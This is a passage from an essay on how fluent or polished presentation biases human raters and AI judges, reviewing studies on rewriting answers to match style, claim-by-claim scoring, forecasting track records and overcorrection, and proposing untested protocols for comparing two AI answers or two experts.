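The checklist had the models compare qualifications, frequency, scope and similar details. It helped a great deal, but Kaliutau did not test how often it leads a model to reject a faithful paraphrase. He also reviewed 24 of the rewrites and found that 20 of them had possible changes of meaning besides the planted one, so some of the extra approvals may be due to other differences between the texts.

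Rewriting only one of two answers can also bias the comparison, because the rewriter changes more than it is asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, point out that a model asked to change one feature, such as the sentiment of a film review, also corrects typing errors and adjusts the tone. They therefore rewrite the text a second time to restore the original feature, and compare the two rewrites. The unwanted changes then cancel on average, provided they do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and add the same amount to every score. For the same reason, both AI answers should go through the rewriter, even if one already has the right style. This cancels cosmetic changes, but if the rewriter drops a qualification from one answer, that error remains.

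Instructions also give only partial control over how a model rewrites text. *Voice Under Revision* (2026) found that telling models to preserve a writer's voice reduced the average change in 13 features of style by about a third, from 1.11 to 0.76 standard deviations.

The evidence that matching styles reduces bias comes from AI judges. In *Beyond the Surface*, rewriting answers in a humorous style lowered one model's measured preference for its own answers from 8.4 to 5.9 percent. *Fairness or Fluency?* describes a stricter method, where a model writes two responses that are identical except for the answer. That works for questions with short answers, but with longer answers it removes the reasoning that might distinguish them. Apparently no one has tested whether style-matched answers lead people to better verdicts.

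### Changing the task

Raters can also score an answer claim by claim instead of giving an overall impression. They list the claims, mark each as right, wrong or unsupported, and calculate the score with a fixed rule. This makes it harder for a pleasant style to raise the score, but it takes longer and may miss whether the claims form a good argument.

The evidence that rating criteria help is mixed. In the British accent experiment, asking raters to commit to objective criteria beforehand helped only some raters or some candidates. Criteria also do not stop one impression from affecting another, since the crowdworkers who saw irrelevant answers reported extra factual errors in them. It would be safer to give different criteria to different raters, or to show raters each claim without the answer it came from.

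Raters also need a way to check the claims. Paying them to be accurate is not enough. In *Monetary incentives do not reduce the repetition-induced truth effect*, Speckmann and Unkelbach (2021) paid people for correct judgments and found no improvement. Sources could supply the knowledge that Brashier's students sometimes lacked. In an article on Brashier's study, the British Psychological Society asked whether checking outside sources also protects people. The researchers who compared scientific AI answers had sources and did not favour longer answers, but this may be because of their expertise.

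Specialists are scarce and expensive, and expertise without time may not be enough, as the economists' hurried judgments of edited papers suggest.

For people who make predictions, a track record offers evidence that does not depend on delivery. A common measure is the Brier score, the average of

(probability given − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 percent chance scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't.

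However, people may not fully use such a record. When Taveras and colleagues gave employers information about a worker's test performance in a further experiment, the gap in pay offers disappeared for mathematics, but a gap of 10.2 cents remained for verbal skills. Listeners may rely on a record instead of an accent only when they think the accent has little to do with the skill.

### Overcorrection

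Clear expression helps readers understand, so a rater who gives no credit for it also makes a mistake. Language editing raised the economists' quality ratings by about 0.4 points out of 10. Suppose *u* points of this came from better understanding and *f* points from misread ease:

u + f = 0.4

Raters who keep the whole gain score the edited papers *f* points too high, and raters who remove it all score them *u* points too low. Removing it all is therefore worse whenever understanding accounts for more than half of the gain. If *u* were 0.3 and *f* were 0.1, removing the whole gain would triple the error, from 0.1 to 0.3 points, though nobody knows the real split for these papers.

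A standard deduction would also be wrong for many individual texts. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, readers preferred AI-polished versions on average, but they preferred the human original for a substantial share of texts and had no clear preference for many others. Deducting the average advantage from every polished text would penalize those that gained nothing from the polishing.

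AI judges also differ in how much correction they need. In a small formatting test in *Judging the Judges*, four of five AI judges chose formatted answers 17 to 40 percentage points more often than the two human readers did. The fifth, GPT-4o, chose them about as often as the human readers, so it may need no correction.

General suspicion has a similar drawback. Jalbert and colleagues gave people early warnings, which reduced their belief in repeated claims but did not make them better at telling true claims from false ones. Distrust of polished prose could likewise hurt experts who use AI to express knowledge they would struggle to convey in their own English. A good correction has to measure understanding separately, so that it preserves the part of fluency's advantage that is deserved.

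### A protocol for comparing two AI answers

This is a proposal. Researchers have tested some of its parts, mostly with AI judges, but apparently never the whole procedure with people.

1. Before reading the answers, decide what a good answer must contain and how much an error should cost.
2. Have one model rewrite both answers under the same instructions. Reject any rewrite that loses a number or shares too few words with the original, two checks that *DynaCF* (2026) applies to rewritten training data. Then compare every "may", "often" and "about" with the original wording.
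3. Give the rewrites to raters in random order, with sources and enough time. They mark each claim as right, wrong or unverifiable, and do not pick a winner.
4. Give the original answers to separate groups of readers, one answer per group, and test what they understood with a short quiz.
5. Combine the results with a rule chosen in advance, such as

score = share of quiz questions answered correctly × (right claims − 2 × wrong claims)

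Suppose answer A has headings and bold text, and its readers get 80 percent of the quiz right. It makes four correct claims, one wrong claim and one unverifiable claim. The wrong claim subtracts two points and the unverifiable one counts for zero, so A scores 0.8 × (4 − 2) = 1.6. Answer B is plain and harder to follow, and its readers get 70 percent right. But it makes five correct claims and one unverifiable one, so it scores higher, at 0.7 × 5 = 3.5.

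If A's wrong claim had been right, A would have scored 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 and won because its readers learned more. Under this rule, A earns credit for clarity but not for merely looking thorough. The penalty of 2 is a choice, and it should be higher for a medical question. The procedure is too slow for every vote on a public site, but a site could run it on a few hundred pairs to see how often the winner differs from the one chosen by ordinary votes.

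### A protocol for comparing two experts

This procedure is also an untested proposal.

1. Ask both experts the same questions. Divide their replies into facts that someone can check now, forecasts with a date, and judgments that nobody can check soon.
2. Transcribe the replies and remove the names. Apply the same light edits to both, and have each expert confirm that the meaning is unchanged.
3. Have readers check the facts against sources and summarise each argument. If a summary is wrong, they reread the argument before rating it.
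4. Compare the experts' past forecasts, using only questions that both answered.
5. Reveal the names, interests and recordings last. Readers may then change a rating only if they can give a reason that concerns the claim or the expert's knowledge, such as a qualification they had missed in print.

Suppose both experts forecast five events, of which only the first two happened. Expert A gave probabilities of 90, 80, 70, 30 and 20 percent, and expert B gave 60, 60, 50, 40 and 40 percent. Their Brier scores are 0.134 and 0.178, so A did better. But A's advantage varied from question to question, with a standard deviation of about 0.16. If the true advantage were 0.044, detecting it with 80 percent power would take (2.8 × 0.16 / 0.044)², or roughly 100 questions.

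Few experts have made that many public forecasts on the same questions as an opponent, and none has a track record in predicting human extinction. If neither the facts nor the forecasts favor one expert over the other, readers should report a tie instead of choosing based on the recordings.
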